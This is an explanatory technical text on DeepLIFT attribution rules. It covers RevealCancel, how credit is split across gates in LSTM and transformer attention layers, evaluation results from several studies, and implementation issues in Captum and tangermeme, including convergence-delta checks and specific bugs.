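Yet the minimum would be 0 if either input had stayed at 0. The error is in the second step, which credits i₂ with lowering the ReLU's output by 3, even though i₂ can lower that output only because i₁ has raised it. If i₁ were 0, raising i₂ would leave the ReLU's output at 0. Gradient × input and integrated gradients also miss the larger input's contribution, because the gradient of a minimum with respect to that input is zero.

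### The RevealCancel rule

RevealCancel is DeepLIFT's remedy. It collects everything that pushes a nonlinearity's input up into one change, Δx⁺, and everything that pushes it down into another, Δx⁻. For a nonlinearity f with reference input x⁰, the rule averages the effect of each change over the two orders in which they could happen:

Δy⁺ = ½ (f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)) + ½ (f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻))

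Δy⁻ = ½ (f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)) + ½ (f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺))

The positive inputs have the multiplier Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and the negative ones Δy⁻/Δx⁻. Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ are the Shapley values of a game with two players, the positive input change Δx⁺ and the negative input change Δx⁻.

At (5, 3), the rise is 5 and the fall is −3. The rise lifts the ReLU's output by 5 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes second, which averages 3.5. The fall has no effect if it comes first and lowers the output by 3 if it comes second, which averages −1.5. i₁ now contributes 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 to the minimum, and i₂ contributes 0 − (−1.5) = 1.5. When the reference is zero and both inputs are positive, each input gets half of the minimum.

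RevealCancel helps only when some inputs raise the sum inside the relu and others lower it. In the earlier network relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (2, 1), both inputs raise the sum, so there is no negative contribution to treat separately. RevealCancel therefore gives the same scores as the Rescale rule, and these scores differ from the Shapley values.

RevealCancel can also amplify noise. Suppose a motif detector computes relu(p + n − 2), where p rises from 0 to 3 because some letters match the motif and n falls from 0 to −2 because others do not. The sum goes from −2 to −1, so the detector is inactive on both the reference and the input. The Rescale rule assigns both p and n a score of 0. RevealCancel assigns them 0.5 and −0.5, because p alone would have activated the detector. If partial matches like this occur by chance, these nonzero scores are noise.

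### Digits and DNA favoured different settings

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules by turning one handwritten digit into another. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, they scored every pixel for both classes and erased up to 157 of the 784 pixels, starting with those that most favoured 8 over 3. They measured how far this moved the network's log-odds towards 3. Over 1,000 images, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel moved the log-odds further than the other backpropagation methods, including integrated gradients. Replacing RevealCancel with the Rescale rule in some layers made the result worse.

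The DNA network in the DeepLIFT paper had three outputs, which detected the GATA1 motif, the TAL1 motif, and the two together. The simulated sequences were split equally among those with both motifs, only GATA1, only TAL1, and neither. The output for the two together resembles a minimum, and for this output the Rescale rule sometimes wrongly gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less when both motifs were present. Integrated gradients and gradient × input made the same mistake, but RevealCancel never did.

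But using RevealCancel on every layer also produced noisier scores. The researchers preferred to use RevealCancel on the dense layer and the Rescale rule on the two convolutional layers. They suggest that the convolutional units act as motif detectors, so the input to a unit that does not fire may be only noise. The dense layer combines the detectors' outputs to determine whether both motifs are present.

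Applying RevealCancel throughout the network worked best for digits, and the mixture worked best for DNA. The explanation for the difference is plausible, but it is little help with a new network whose layers have less obvious roles. The gain may also be small, as it was in the later benchmark by Prakash and colleagues.

### Splitting the change in a product

Let y = g × z, where g is a gate and z the signal it multiplies. Writing each as its reference value plus its difference gives

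Δy = (g⁰ + Δg)(z⁰ + Δz) − g⁰z⁰ = g⁰Δz + z⁰Δg + ΔgΔz.

The term g⁰Δz is the change in output if only the signal had changed, so it belongs to the signal. By the same reasoning, z⁰Δg belongs to the gate. The cross term, ΔgΔz, exists only because both changed. In their 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues give half of it to each:

C(z→y) = Δz × (g⁰ + Δg/2)

C(g→y) = Δg × (z⁰ + Δz/2)

Each multiplier is the average of the other factor's values on the reference and the input. The preprint calls these multipliers "viable choices", and summation-to-delta would allow any other division of the cross term. But the equal split has further support, because it gives the same contributions as Shapley values and integrated gradients for a single product.

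Suppose the gate goes from 0.5 to 1 and the signal from 0 to 4, so the output rises from 0 to 4. The signal contributes 4 × 0.75 = 3 and the gate contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1. Multiplying each gradient by the difference-from-reference would instead give 4 to the signal and 2 to the gate, for a total of 6. The total is 2 too high because this method counts the cross term, 0.5 × 4, twice.

The next table changes only the gate's reference value. The input is still (1, 4), the signal's reference is still 0, and the output still rises by 4.

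| Gate's reference | Signal's contribution | Gate's contribution | Total from gradient × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The division of credit between gate and signal therefore depends on the reference, even though the total does not change here. It also depends on the network's biases, although DeepLIFT never assigns credit to a bias. If a sigmoid gate receives no input on the reference and has no bias, its reference value is 0.5. With a bias of 3, its reference value is about 0.95, so the signal contributes about 3.9 and the gate about 0.1.

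Double counting may also explain why Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT differed from integrated gradients on a text model with gates, because they passed credit through products with ordinary gradients. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) point this out in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*. They were discussing layer-wise relevance propagation, and concluded that the earlier results for that method on recurrent networks were inconclusive.

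### Treating the gate as a weight

*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) introduced a rival rule for layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides up the output itself instead of its difference from a reference output. When credit reaches a product of a gate and a signal, the rule gives all of it to the signal. It treats the gate like a weight in a weighted sum, which affects how much the signal contributes but receives no credit itself.

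*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for assigning all the credit to the signal and none to the gate. First, the designers of the LSTM meant gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. Second, the paper divides up the product of gate and signal by expanding around a nearby point where the product is zero. A sigmoid is never exactly zero, so the product can be zero only if the signal is. The nearest such point leaves the gate at its actual value and sets the signal to zero. Since the gate does not change between that point and the input, it gets no credit.

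That argument amounts to choosing the reference in the bottom row of the table, where the gate's reference value equals its actual value of 1 and the equal split assigns the entire contribution to the signal. In DeepLIFT, however, a single reference input determines the reference values of all the units, so some gates will usually have reference values that differ from their actual values.

When applied to DeepLIFT, this rule can give contributions that do not sum to the change in output. Suppose the gate goes from 0.5 to 1 and the signal from 2 to 4, so the output rises from 1 to 4. If the gate counts as a fixed weight of 1, the signal contributes 2, which is 1 less than the output's change of 3. The missing amount is always z⁰Δg, so the rule is exact when the signal's reference is zero or the gate does not change. Alternatively, the signal could receive the whole change, with a multiplier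 of 3/2. That preserves the total but requires dividing by zero if the gate changes and the signal does not, much like the 2016 rule for max-pooling.

### Experiments on recurrent networks

In a 2019 evaluation, Arras and colleagues compared four layer-wise relevance propagation rules for dividing credit between a gate and a signal. One rule gives all the credit to the signal, another gives half to each, and the other two divide it in proportion to their values or their absolute values.

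The first test used arithmetic, where the right answer was known. Fifty LSTMs with one hidden unit learned to read a sequence of numbers and add the two in marked positions, and another 50 learned to subtract the second from the first. A good explanation should give each of the two numbers a score that tracks its value, so the correlation between score and value should be 1 for both numbers in addition, and 1 for the first and −1 for the second in subtraction.

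They also tested a larger LSTM that classified film reviews by sentiment. They took 1,849 sentences of at least ten words, kept those that the network classified correctly, removed up to three of the highest-scoring words from each and measured how much accuracy fell. On their scale, 0 is the fall from removing random words, and 100 is the fall from removing the words whose individual deletion lowers the predicted probability most.

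| Rule for a gated signal | Addition | Subtraction | Word removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.99 and −0.99 | 97 |
| Half each | 0.29 and 0.51 | 0.08 and −0.29 | −3 |
| Proportional | 0.01 and 0.10 | 0.03 and −0.08 | 15 |
| Proportional to absolute value | 0.07 and 0.12 | 0.01 and −0.23 | −1 |

Giving everything to the signal was clearly the best of the four. Gradient × input also passed the arithmetic tests, with absolute correlations of at least 0.98, but scored only 66 on word removal.

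DeepLIFT's equal split halves only the cross term, so the poor result for equal halves does not carry over to it. An LSTM's memory passes through a forget gate at every step, so a rule that always gives the gate half of the credit reduces the memory's share to 1/1,024 of its original value over ten steps. Under DeepLIFT's rule, a forget gate with the same value on the reference and the input receives no credit. Arras and colleagues did not test this rule.

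In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (2018), Poerner, Roth and Schütze tested DeepLIFT on gated networks, treating the gates as weights. They used an LSTM, a simpler design called a gated recurrent unit (GRU), and a "quasi-recurrent" version of each, which replaces some of the recurrence with convolutions. The reference input was all-zero word embeddings.

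One test joined ten sentences from different newsgroup posts into a hybrid document. The highest-scoring word should come from a post on the topic the network assigned to the document. It did for 78 to 84 per cent of the documents with DeepLIFT and for 60 to 81 per cent with integrated gradients. The gap was widest on the quasi-LSTM (16 percentage points) and the LSTM (18 points). A randomly chosen word would meet this test about 20 per cent of the time.

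In another test, networks predicted whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. The highest-scoring word should be the verb's subject, which may be many words back. When the prediction was correct, DeepLIFT scored the subject highest 85 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 78 to 90 per cent for integrated gradients and 27 per cent for random choice. Layer-wise relevance propagation with the same treatment of gates performed almost identically to DeepLIFT in both tests.

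These results show that DeepLIFT can work well on gated networks when gates receive no credit. Poerner and colleagues did not try the equal split, so we cannot compare the two approaches from these results.

### Whether an opening gate deserves credit

The strict view of gates has a practical appeal. Credit given to a gate passes back to whatever opened it, which in an LSTM means the current word and the network's earlier state. If a gate opens at a full stop and lets through a number that the network read ten steps earlier, most users would want the number to get the credit rather than the full stop.

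But the word that controls a gate can be essential to the meaning. In "not good", a network might use "not" to close the gate on the positive signal from "good". Arras and colleagues found that negations received high scores even under a rule that ignores gates. Over 213 phrases of this kind that the network classed as negative, the negation scored 2.5 on average and the positive word −1.4. The negation also enters the network as a signal, so it can get credit without any passing through the gates. In a network that handled negation only through its gates, the negation could not get credit this way.

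The case for crediting gates is strongest when the signal does not change. Suppose the signal is 4 on both the reference and the input, and the gate opens from 0 to 1. The output rises from 0 to 4 entirely because of the gate, and DeepLIFT's equal split credits the gate with all 4. If the gate is treated as a weight, it gets no credit. The signal gets none either, because its difference-from-reference is zero, so the rise is not attributed to anything.

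Giving all the credit to the signal is reasonable when explaining what the output is made of, since an open gate with no signal produces nothing. DeepLIFT is defined to explain why the output differs from a reference output, so it cannot leave out the gate if the gate is what changed. The equal split therefore suits DeepLIFT better in principle, although the experiments so far favour giving all the credit to the signal.

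Network design can make the choice less important. Arras and colleagues propose LSTMs whose input and output gates depend only on the network's memory, not the current input, and whose forget gate always stays at 1. The current input then reaches the memory only as a signal. Fixing the forget gate also keeps old signals from fading. When gates act as weights, a forget gate at 0.9 leaves about 12 per cent of a signal's credit after 20 steps.

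### Attention and gated layers in transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which contain several products and do not always have an obvious gate. In an attention layer, every token (a word or part of one) has three lists of numbers called its query, key and value. The layer multiplies one token's query by the keys of the others to get a score for each, and a softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results to get the output.

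Attention weights act somewhat like gates on the values. A query and a key play symmetrical roles, so neither is clearly the gate. Many models also have gated feed-forward layers, which compute two sets of weighted sums from the same input, pass one set through a smooth nonlinearity and multiply the two. The nonlinearity is commonly SiLU, x × sigmoid(x). Unlike a sigmoid, SiLU can be zero or negative, so the mathematical argument for giving gates no credit does not apply.

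Relevance propagation researchers have applied both older rules to attention. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes methods that treat the attention weights as gates that receive no credit, holding them fixed and passing credit only through the values. It contrasts these with AttnLRP, which also passes credit through the softmax and the product of queries and keys. AttnLRP gives each factor in a product half of the credit. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts AttnLRP's rules for models that handle both images and text.

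When a product has three factors, giving each factor half at every multiplication makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, they get 6 each and the third gets 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. DeepLIFT's equal split gives the same scores when every reference is zero, whereas the Shapley values of the whole product are 8 each.

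You et al. also built two attention networks without a softmax that shared weights and computed the same function, but multiplied the queries, keys and values in different orders. On small images of digits, the correlation between the two networks' scores was only 0.79 for AttnLRP, compared with 1 for integrated gradients.

The evidence on which rule works better for real transformers is mixed. You and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge the sentiment of short film reviews, then compared each rule's scores with the effect of masking one token at a time. The correlation was 0.52 when they held the attention weights fixed and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. But masking one token at a time is a questionable measure because it misses features that can stand in for each other, as in the saturated network at the start. On the short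 reviews, AttnLRP did slightly better in a test that removed many tokens in order of their scores.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, returned to subject-verb agreement, using about 29,000 sentences and three model families. They attributed the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural forms of the verb to the input tokens. The table gives the share of correct predictions for which the subject was among the two tokens with the highest attribution scores.

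| Model | Attention weights held fixed | AttnLRP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| BERT large | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.24 |

AttnLRP was better on BERT and Llama, and holding the weights fixed was better on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the models share most of their components. The BERT result is also the opposite of the masking experiment's, though the tasks and measures differed. In both studies, the methods handled the softmax differently as well as the products, so neither study isolates the effect of the equal split.

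These experiments are only indirect evidence about DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT's equal split matches AttnLRP's when both factors have a reference of zero, but attention weights add up to 1 on the reference too, so they cannot all be zero. Suppose a token's weight falls from 0.25 on the reference to 0.05 on the input, while one entry in its value vector rises from 0 to 4. The product rises from 0 to 0.2. AttnLRP gives 0.1 to each factor, whereas DeepLIFT gives 0.6 to the value and −0.4 to the weight, because the fall in attention made the output smaller than it would otherwise have been.

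### The rules in Captum

Captum's rules for individual operations compute Shapley values for the product, quotient or element-by-element minimum of two varying signals, as they do for the larger of two separate signals. For a product, this gives the preprint's equal split. The same split applies to matrix multiplication, which attention layers use for both of their products, so the multiplier for each matrix uses the average of the other matrix's actual and reference values.

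*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) argues that relevance propagation rules should be defined for each operation rather than each type of layer. Designers keep inventing new types of layer, and each would otherwise need its own rule, but most consist of the same few operations. Captum's coverage is incomplete because its list of nonlinearities does not include SiLU.

The scores for a minimum, like those for a maximum, depend on how a programmer writes it. Captum supports the Rescale rule but not RevealCancel. For the minimum of 5 and 3 with a reference of zero, it therefore gives scores of 0 and 3 if the minimum is built from a ReLU, but 1.5 for each input if the code calls the built-in minimum.

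Softmax is a more serious case. Suppose two attention scores go from (0, 0) to (2, 1), which raises the first weight from 0.5 to about 0.73. The Shapley values for this change are about 0.42 for the first score, whose rise increased the weight, and −0.19 for the second, whose rise decreased it. Captum has two ways of handling softmax, and neither produces these values.

If the softmax is a separate layer, Captum treats each weight as though it depended only on its own score, so the first score gets the whole 0.23 and the second gets nothing. If the programmer calls softmax as a function, Captum breaks it into smaller steps, the first of which subtracts the largest score from all of them to keep the numbers manageable. That turns (2, 1) into (0, −1) and leaves the reference at (0, 0). The first score now appears unchanged, so it gets nothing. The total is correct in both cases, but here the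 second score gets +0.23 for a rise that actually lowered the weight.

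## What the summation check catches in software

A library can apply a different rule from the one in the paper it implements. Summation-to-delta makes some of these errors easy to find, because a user can add up the scores and compare the total with the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the reference.

### How libraries compute the scores

Captum puts the input and the reference into one batch, so the network processes them together. Hooks, which are small functions that PyTorch calls whenever it uses a particular layer, record the inputs and outputs of each nonlinear layer that Captum recognises. Captum then backpropagates as usual, except that a second hook at each recorded layer replaces the gradient with DeepLIFT's multiplier, such as Δy/Δx for a ReLU. PyHealth, a library for medical prediction models, runs the reference first and then the input.

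Weighted sums need no hook because their gradients are the weights, which are also the linear rule's multipliers. The software therefore changes the gradient only at layers on its list of nonlinear layers. This fails when a nonlinear operation is missing from the list. Suppose a custom layer cubes its input, which is 1 on the reference and 2 on the explained input. The output rises from 1 to 8, so the multiplier should be 7. The software instead uses the gradient at 2, which is 12, usually without an error message.

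### Reading the convergence delta

The *convergence delta* is the amount by which the scores miss the correct total. For a network F, an input x and a reference r,

convergence delta = (sum of the contributions) − (F(x) − F(r)).

In the cube example it is 12 − 7 = 5. Some software reports only the absolute value.

The name "convergence delta" suits integrated gradients better than DeepLIFT. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the library's project page, recommends using more steps when integrated gradients gives a large delta. DeepLIFT has no steps to add, so a large delta means a rule or a setting is wrong. One such setting is dropout, which randomly switches units off during training and must be off when DeepLIFT runs.

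A small delta is normal because computers round numbers. The documentation for tangermeme and its companion page, tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, contain examples of both kinds of error. They use Beluga, one of the DNA networks from the earlier benchmark, and a network that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA. Each range below covers 20 shuffled references, ignoring signs:

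| Network and setting | Convergence deltas |
|---|---|
| GATA2 network, ordinary processor | 0 to 0.0000002 |
| GATA2 network, graphics processor (GPU) | 0.000005 to 0.000095 |
| GATA2 network, double precision, either processor | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Beluga, GPU | 0.00002 to 0.0005 |
| Beluga, GPU, with the ReLU rule switched off | 1.8 to 12.1 |

According to tangermeme, an unrecognised operation routinely gives deltas above 0.01, while rounding error is usually 0.001 or less. If the cause is unclear, the user can rerun a few examples in double precision, which stores each number with about twice as many digits. This nearly eliminates rounding error but not the error from a wrong rule. Some GPU routines for max-pooling also give slightly different results from one run to the next.

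How serious a delta is also depends on the size of the predictions. A delta of 0.0001 is harmless if the predictions are above 0.1, but a delta of 0.00001 is serious if the predictions are equally small. Tangermeme's *deep_lift_shap* function checks every pair of input and reference and warns when a delta exceeds 0.001. This fixed threshold would miss a complete failure in a network whose outputs are all around 0.00001.

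Captum calculates the deltas only on request. With several references, it returns a signed delta for each input-reference pair, and the project page suggests averaging them for each input. But deltas of +1 and −1 average to zero, so the largest absolute value is a safer summary.

The example on the project page uses a toy network with two linear layers and one ReLU, for which the Rescale rule should be exact. The printed deltas are zero with a single reference, but with ten references some reach almost 0.03 in magnitude, which is far too large for rounding error. The output may come from an older version of the code, but the page does not comment on the discrepancy.

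### A motif that disappeared

The GATA2 network takes 2,114 letters of DNA as input and predicts both the total binding in a region and how that binding is spread over 1,000 positions. Both tangermeme and Captum handled the total-binding output correctly and gave identical scores for it.

DeepLIFT explains one number at a time, so the researcher has to reduce the profile to a single number. Researchers usually multiply each position's raw score by its softmax probability and add up the 1,000 products. This multiplication was not in either library's list, so both treated it as linear.

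The demonstration used a random sequence with the strong GATA2 motif AGATAAG in the middle and 20 shuffled references. With the multiplication unregistered, the deltas ranged from 0.66 to 1.40, and tangermeme issued a warning that they were too high. Registering the operation reduced them to below one millionth. The motif stood out both times, but its scores were much lower in the corrected version.

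With a weaker motif, GATAA, the correction changed the conclusion. The faulty scores, with deltas from 0.61 to 1.06, highlighted the motif, but the corrected scores did not. A user who saw only the faulty scores would have had little reason to doubt them, because the motif was familiar and in a plausible place.

Captum produced the same faulty scores for the strong motif without any warning about the total. At the time of the demonstration, the only way its author found to register the operation was to edit a dictionary in Captum's internal code. In tangermeme, the user can pass the operation as an argument, but it must have as many outputs as inputs. The first attempt failed with an error because it registered the whole calculation, which turns 1,000 numbers into one. Registering only the multiplication and leaving the final sum as a linear step solved the problem.

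The small deltas do not prove that the corrected scores are right. The registered rule credits the change in each product to the raw score at the same position, although the softmax makes every probability depend on all 1,000 raw scores. Captum makes the same simplification for a softmax layer. The network's predictions are better evidence. The predicted profile had clear peaks on either side of the strong motif but was nearly flat around the weak one, which agrees with the corrected scores.

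### A false alarm

A large delta can also appear when the scores are correct. For the GATA2 network's first output, Captum reported deltas between −2.3 and −3.8, even though its scores matched tangermeme's.

The cause was an adjustment that researchers often make for DNA. Each position holds exactly one letter, so changing a C to an A adds an A and removes a C. The adjustment combines the two effects into one score for the letter that is present. Captum calculated the delta from the adjusted scores, which no longer satisfy the sum in its original form. Without the adjustment, the deltas were no larger than about 0.0000002.

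Captum's documentation warns that the delta is guaranteed only with its standard scores. tangermeme avoids the problem by checking the sum before the adjustment. Users cannot easily repeat that check on Captum's final scores, because the sum must hold for each reference separately and Captum averages the scores over the references.

### Faults in Captum's max-pooling code

Max-pooling is more prone to programming errors than a ReLU because its input and output have different sizes. In 2020, a Captum user tried to score the layers of VGG16 and found that all but the max-pooling layers worked. Lightrun's *LayerDeepLift fails when used on a MaxPooling layer?* reproduces the report. The program stopped because it tried to combine an array 28 positions wide with one 14 positions wide, the widths before and after pooling.

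Captum's hook returned a copy of the layer's output, which triggered a PyTorch bug that gave the pooling rule a gradient of the wrong size. The PyTorch Forums thread *MaxPool1d input gradient shape different from input* describes a similar mismatch for one-dimensional pooling, the kind that DNA networks use.

*Assert grad_input and inputs in DeepLift and fix the layer attribution issue* (NarineK, 2020) proposed a repair for max-pooling. A reviewer then found that the same fault affected ReLUs, where it caused no error message because a ReLU's input and output have the same size. In the reviewer's test, a unit should have scored 3 but scored 0.69. Its input had risen from −10 to 3 and its output from 0 to 3, so the ReLU's multiplier was 3/13. Captum should have scored the ReLU's output without this multiplier, but it applied it anyway and got 3 × 3/13, or about 0.69. The four scores in the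 test should have added up to 42 but came to about 39.7, so the convergence delta would have revealed the error.

The final repair removed the hook from the layer the user was scoring. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* lists this repair under Captum 0.3.0, released in November 2020.

A later fault, which was harder to notice, arose when Captum changed how its hooks receive gradients between versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0. The hooks used to receive a one-item list containing the whole batch's gradients, and the code took the first item. In the new version, they received the gradients directly. Captum updated the ReLU rule to match, but the max-pooling rule still took the first item, which was now the gradient for the first example only. A user reported this as issue 1276, probably in late April 2024, since Captum's *Issues* page gives 21 April for the previous issue.

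The pooling rule uses that gradient only for units whose activation equals its reference value, so the fault gave those units a multiplier from another example. The summation check cannot detect this because the inputs' contributions to an unchanged unit add up to zero, and multiplying them all by the same number leaves the sum at zero.

The damage was probably limited in practice. With one input and one reference, the first example is the correct one. In the usual order of convolution, ReLU and pooling, most unchanged units are inactive on both the input and the reference, so the ReLU below has a multiplier of zero and removes the wrong value before it reaches the layers below. A network that pools before its ReLU lacks this protection.

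The release notes up to 0.8.0 list no fix, but Captum's code from June 2026 uses the gradients for the whole batch. tangermeme's code is based on Captum's, but its hooks still receive gradients as a list, so it should not have the same bug. Its developers also test that the sum holds for common layers. These tests would catch an error like the ReLU one from 2020, but not the one in issue 1276.

SHAP's PyTorch version had a broader gap because its hooks could attach to layers but not to functions that a programmer calls directly. When the code was merged, a maintainer wrote on GitHub that this would "probably cause trouble for people".

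### What Captum covered by June 2026

Captum used to have the same gap. Its hooks worked only on layers, so they missed a ReLU applied by calling a function, even though the result is identical. The June 2026 code also intercepts function calls while the network runs. It applies the Rescale rule to common one-input functions, including the exponential and the square, and the two-winner rule to max-pooling. It also covers functions that take the largest value along a whole dimension, for example to find the strongest motif match anywhere in a sequence.

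Layer hooks could not reach products of two varying signals, but these products now get the equal split described earlier. Captum should therefore detect the multiplication in the GATA2 example without registration. If only one signal varies, as when a network caps an activation at a fixed limit, the Rescale rule applies.

Version 0.9.0 probably introduced these rules. They do not appear in the release notes up to 0.8.0, and 0.9.0, the next release, was available by July 2026.

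The code still has several gaps:

- It does not include the RevealCancel rule, which the documentation promises for a later release. The original kundajelab library has it, but its developers list tests only with Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14.0, both from several years ago.
- PyTorch's built-in LSTMs and GRUs hide their gates from Captum, so users have to rebuild these networks from simpler parts.
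- A network that uses the same ReLU layer object in two places can stop with an error. The remedy is to create a separate object for each place.
- Many operations are still missing, including logarithms, the smallest value along a dimension, and adaptive max-pooling, which adjusts its windows to produce an output of a fixed size.
- Transformers often use PyTorch's built-in layer normalisation and its combined attention function. Captum recognises neither, although it covers many of the steps when a programmer writes them out separately.

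Unlisted operations keep their ordinary gradients, as before, and Captum still does not calculate the convergence delta unless the user asks for it.

### Errors that leave the total correct

A wrong rule can pass the check with one reference and fail it with another. Adaptive max-pooling in Captum follows the gradient rule, which gives the right total when all the units in a window have the same reference activation. A user who tests a DNA network using a reference with the same letter frequencies at every position might find a delta of zero, then switch to shuffled references and get wrong totals. The check should therefore use the same references as the analysis and more than one input.

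Because the delta is a single number, errors in different parts of a network can also cancel. Even if every layer's total is correct, the credit can go to the wrong feature. In the earlier example of a max over two units, four rules gave the correct total of −2 but divided it differently between the units.

A poor reference does not affect the delta at all, since summation-to-delta holds for every reference.
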